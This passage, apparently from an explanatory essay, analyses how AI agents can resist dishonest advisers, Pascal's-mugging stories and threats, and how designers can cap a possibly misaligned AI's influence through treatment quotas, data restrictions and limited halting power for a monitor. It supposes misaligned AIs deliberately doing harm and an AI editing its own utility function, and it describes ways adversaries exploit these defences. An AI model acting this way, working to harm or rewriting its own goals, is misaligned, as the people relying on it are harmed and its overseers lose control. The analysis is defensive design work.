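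An adviser that is probably lying can still be useful if there are many possible answers. Suppose one of ten valves is faulty, each is equally likely, and an honest adviser knows which. If the adviser is 15% likely to be honest, the valve it names is faulty at least 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess. Dworczak and Smolin show that the chance of honesty needed for an adviser to be useful may be as low as one divided by the number of possible answers. With only two possible answers, it has to exceed 50%.

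The trust region is much less useful for an agent with only two actions and no information of its own. Barring ties, such an agent should either believe every report or ignore them all. Let G be the average gain from continuing, counting only the cases where honest advice favours continuing, and let L be the average loss from continuing in the other cases. The agent should trust the adviser only if λ exceeds max(G, L)/(G + L).

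If an honest adviser always knows whether a disaster is coming, the stop-or-continue example has G at about $10 per period and L at $1,000 / 10,000 = $0.10, so the adviser must be 99% likely to be honest for the agent to act on its advice. If the disaster cost $100,000, L would be $10, and anything above 50% would be enough. At $10 million, the agent would stop by default, and the requirement would return to 99% because a liar could persuade it to continue. Advice is therefore safest to use when the decision was already close. A designer could also give the agent intermediate actions, such as slowing down, so that it can respond to a warning it only partly believes.

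A cautious agent with a trust region is more sceptical of good news than of bad news if mistakes do more harm when a disaster happens. The region then shifts towards reports that disaster is likely. The agent already acts as though disaster were fairly likely, so an alarming lie changes its behaviour less than a reassuring one.

The main weakness is that the agent has to know λ. An adversary could give honest advice for years to build trust, then lie once when it matters. Designers can give the agent a source that deserves more trust, and Forethought suggests reserving channels that developers never use for fake offers. Developers could also keep a channel free of fake warnings, but an adversary who broke into it could do far more damage than a stranger could.

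### Limiting what an adviser can do

If an agent can't tell whether an adviser is honest, its designer can limit the harm a dishonest one could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who lets an AI choose which patients get a treatment. Each treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps them and −1 if it harms them. The designer fixes how many patients the AI may treat and which data it may see, then weighs the best case, where the AI is aligned, against the worst, where it tries to do harm.

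In an example using the proportions from Fudenberg and Liang's paper, a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. If the AI has all the data and treats 400 patients, the result ranges from +400, if all of them are helped, to −400, if all are harmed. Allowing fewer treatments shrinks both numbers equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds generally in their model when the AI's data are unrestricted, so a quota reduces the AI's influence without making that influence any safer.

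Restricting the AI's data can improve the trade-off. Suppose the designer gives the AI only data in which every identifiable subgroup has a success rate of at least one third, and allows 150 treatments. At best, all 150 patients benefit, and at worst, 50 benefit and 100 suffer, for a total of −50. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case values this at +25, compared with −100 for the unrestricted AI and zero for treating nobody.

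The best restrictions are one-sided. If the treatment usually fails, the AI should see data that identify clear successes but not clear harms, and the reverse if it usually works. A designer who becomes more worried should withdraw the AI first from the groups where the usual decision is clearest. In the paper's example, the treatment works for 10% of patients over 75, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 44% of younger adults, so the designer withdraws the AI in that order.

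These results assume the designer knows how much the AI can learn from each piece of data, but a capable AI might infer more from harmless-looking records than the designer expects. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to use real data to derive limits on what the AI can learn.

Quotas are much more useful when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a monitoring AI that knows when disasters are coming may halt our agent's task in one period in 10,000. An aligned monitor uses its one halt to save $1,000, while a misaligned one halts a safe period, which costs $10. The power to halt is then worth granting if the monitor is more than about 1% likely to be aligned, compared with 99% in the earlier calculation with unlimited halts. But if the task is stopped by default and the AI may only restart it, each restart gains $10 at best and risks $1,000, so the threshold stays at 99% even with a quota.

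An adversary can use up the quota by triggering one false alarm early on, which leaves the agent unprotected for the rest of the 10,000 periods. Allowing ten halts would make this harder and would cost the agent at most $100, even if all ten were false alarms.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers think agents should ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cut-off. According to *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet 1 in 144,768. Monton, a modern defender quoted there, considers the choice of cut-off "subjective within reason".

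Buffon's cut-off would stop a maximin agent from giving in to any story it considers less likely than 1 in 10,000. For a claimed loss of $1,000, it would raise the CARA agent's critical credence from 0.0004% to 0.01%. The cut-off wouldn't help the CVaR agent until the claimed loss exceeded about $5,000, because the agent already ignores smaller claims at that credence. The real disasters in the alarm example happen exactly once in 10,000 periods, so a slightly higher cut-off would make the agent ignore them whenever it had no alarm to rely on.

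An adversary can hide a large danger by dividing it into small ones. Suppose a machine is certain to fail, but in one of 20,000 equally likely ways. Each way has a probability below Buffon's cut-off, so an agent that considers them one at a time ignores a failure that is certain to happen. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that either a cut-off will lead agents to ignore risks they shouldn't, even somebody's certain death, or agents with limited time and information won't be able to use it.

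One repair is to add up the probabilities before applying the cut-off. Tail discounting, for example, ranks all the outcomes and ignores a small share of the probability at each end of the ranking. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that under any precise procedure of this kind, either tiny chances of enormous payoffs still dominate the agent's choices or its preferences are circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Circular preferences leave an agent open to money pumps, so adding a cut-off to a CARA agent could remove its immunity to them.

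A dealer can also exploit the cut-off by offering many small risks in turn. Suppose the dealer pays the agent $1 to take on a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing $1 million. The agent ignores the possible loss and accepts, although the average loss is $50 per deal. After 10,000 such deals, the agent has received $10,000 and faces a 39% chance of losing at least $1 million. It could avoid this by judging all the deals together, but only if it knew how many were coming.

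Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson to a rule that ignores abnormal possibilities rather than improbable ones. Any particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but a win would need no special explanation, so the rule would not ignore it. An agent with this rule could dismiss a stranger's claim to control the universe while still preparing for rare mechanical faults. An adversary would therefore do better to describe an invented disaster as an ordinary mechanical fault.

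Another defence uses stochastic dominance to avoid a sharp cut-off. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes that an agent is required to choose an option only if it dominates the alternatives. In an isolated choice, this rule requires very little. But if the agent is also very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, many options with a higher expected value become dominant. Options whose advantage depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff generally don't, so the agent is permitted to refuse Pascal's mugger.

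The word "may" is a weakness here, because the rule doesn't forbid the agent to pay. A designer would need to add something to settle such cases, and an adversary could then target that addition. The approach also works better for an agent that cares about the whole world than for one that cares only about its own wages. It can't be applied to a CARA agent just by adding background uncertainty, because independent background risks don't change such an agent's choices, as Forethought points out.

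### Capping the losses that count

With a cap of $1,000, the agent would treat any larger loss as a loss of $1,000. An adversary would gain nothing by raising the claimed loss from $1,000 to $1 million. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan recommends combining limits on utility with a probability cut-off for AI agents.

Capping losses at $1,000 doesn't protect the CARA agent from a claimed loss of $1,000, which it acts on at a credence of just 0.0004%. Lowering the cap to $100 raises its critical credence to 5.2%, but the agent will then accept almost a 5% chance of losing $1 million in return for $10. A dealer facing that gamble could pay the agent $10 to take it over and save nearly $50,000 on average. The cap has the same effect as the earlier log whose records stopped at $50, except that the designer imposed it deliberately. Discarding outliers from the agent's data carries a similar risk.

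An agent also has no reason to prevent further harm once it is certain to lose the full amount of the cap. If the cap is $100, an adversary could inflict a $100 loss first and then do much worse without resistance. A utility function that flattens gradually would leave the agent some reason to resist, though possibly a weak one.

An AI might also introduce a cap itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI might change its own utility function to become immune to Pascal's mugging. This could protect it if potential muggers knew about the change. It could also enable a new attack, in which someone who wants the AI to stop protecting something keeps threatening that thing until the AI edits out its concern for it.

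Forethought would instead give the AI goals that leave outsiders less to threaten. It advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare. If the AI mainly wants to follow instructions and respect constraints, the worst outcome for it is an egregious violation of them, so a stranger's story about a distant disaster matters less to it. An adversary would then have to impersonate the people who give the instructions, or convince the AI that continuing would break a rule. The drawback is that the AI may do too little about a real danger that its instructions don't cover.

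### Refusing threats

A known policy of refusing threats can remove the reason for making them. To see what it costs, recall Bob, whose $10,000 Alice can destroy if he won't pay her $1,000. Suppose Alice is certain to threaten Bob if he is known to pay, and always carries out her threat if he refuses. The table shows what share of threats a policy of refusal must deter before Bob prefers it to paying.

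| Bob's rule | Share of threats the policy must deter |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 90% |
| CVaR at 5% | 99.5% |
| CARA, a = 0.001 | 99.992% |
| Maximin | all of them |

A cautious agent is therefore unlikely to adopt the policy on its own, although it has the most to gain from deterring threats. Its designer would have to build the policy in and prevent the agent from reconsidering it when a threat arrives.

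Bob can do a little better by giving in occasionally. As before, Alice's threat loses money on average as long as he gives in less than a third of the time. (In general, the limit is c/(d + c), where d is the demand and c is the cost of carrying out the threat.) If he gives in just under a third of the time and she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000, so a risk-neutral Bob needs to deter only 86% of threats.

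The same method works in negotiations. Suppose an agent and another party have to divide $10, and the agent considers $5 each fair. If the other party offers the agent $4 and would keep $6, the agent should accept with a probability just below 5/6, so that the other party averages slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. The driver in the game of chicken who went straight 16% of the time used a similar method, at the risk of a crash if the opponent didn't swerve.

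To set these probabilities, the agent needs to know the other side's payoffs. If Alice uses the earlier lottery, in which a refusal costs her only $50 on average, Bob must keep his probability of giving in below 5%. An agent that knows nothing about the threatener's costs can't safely give in at all.

Adversaries can also exploit randomising by trying repeatedly. If the agent gives in 5% of the time and makes a new random choice for every message, someone who sends the same threat 100 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. In the $10 negotiation, the other side could offer $1, which the agent accepts just under 5/9 of the time, and offer an even split if it refuses, earning about $7.20 on average. The agent should therefore make one random choice for the whole dispute, using a number that nobody can predict from a copy of its software. It then has to turn down some later offers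 that are better for honest reasons, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

Adversaries can also disguise threats as harm that would happen anyway. A policy of refusing to give in to threats has to distinguish such harm from harm that someone arranges to influence the agent, because an agent that refused to respond to any danger would let a falling rock hit it. A lender that repossesses a house after missed payments isn't making a threat in this sense, because it wants its money back whether or not repossession frightens other borrowers. An extortionist could imitate the lender by inventing an independent reason for causing the harm, or imitate the rock by using a machine that nobody can switch off. The policy should cover a machine that somebody built to influence the agent, but the agent may not be able to find out who built it or why.

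A policy of refusing to give in to threats, like the self-driving car's limited punishment of bullies, works only on people who know about it in time. A threatener may also commit to punishing every refusal, whatever the agent's policy. Each side commits because it hopes the other will adapt. If neither does, the threatener carries out the threat, and the agent suffers the full loss unless something like a surrogate goal has made the threat harmless.
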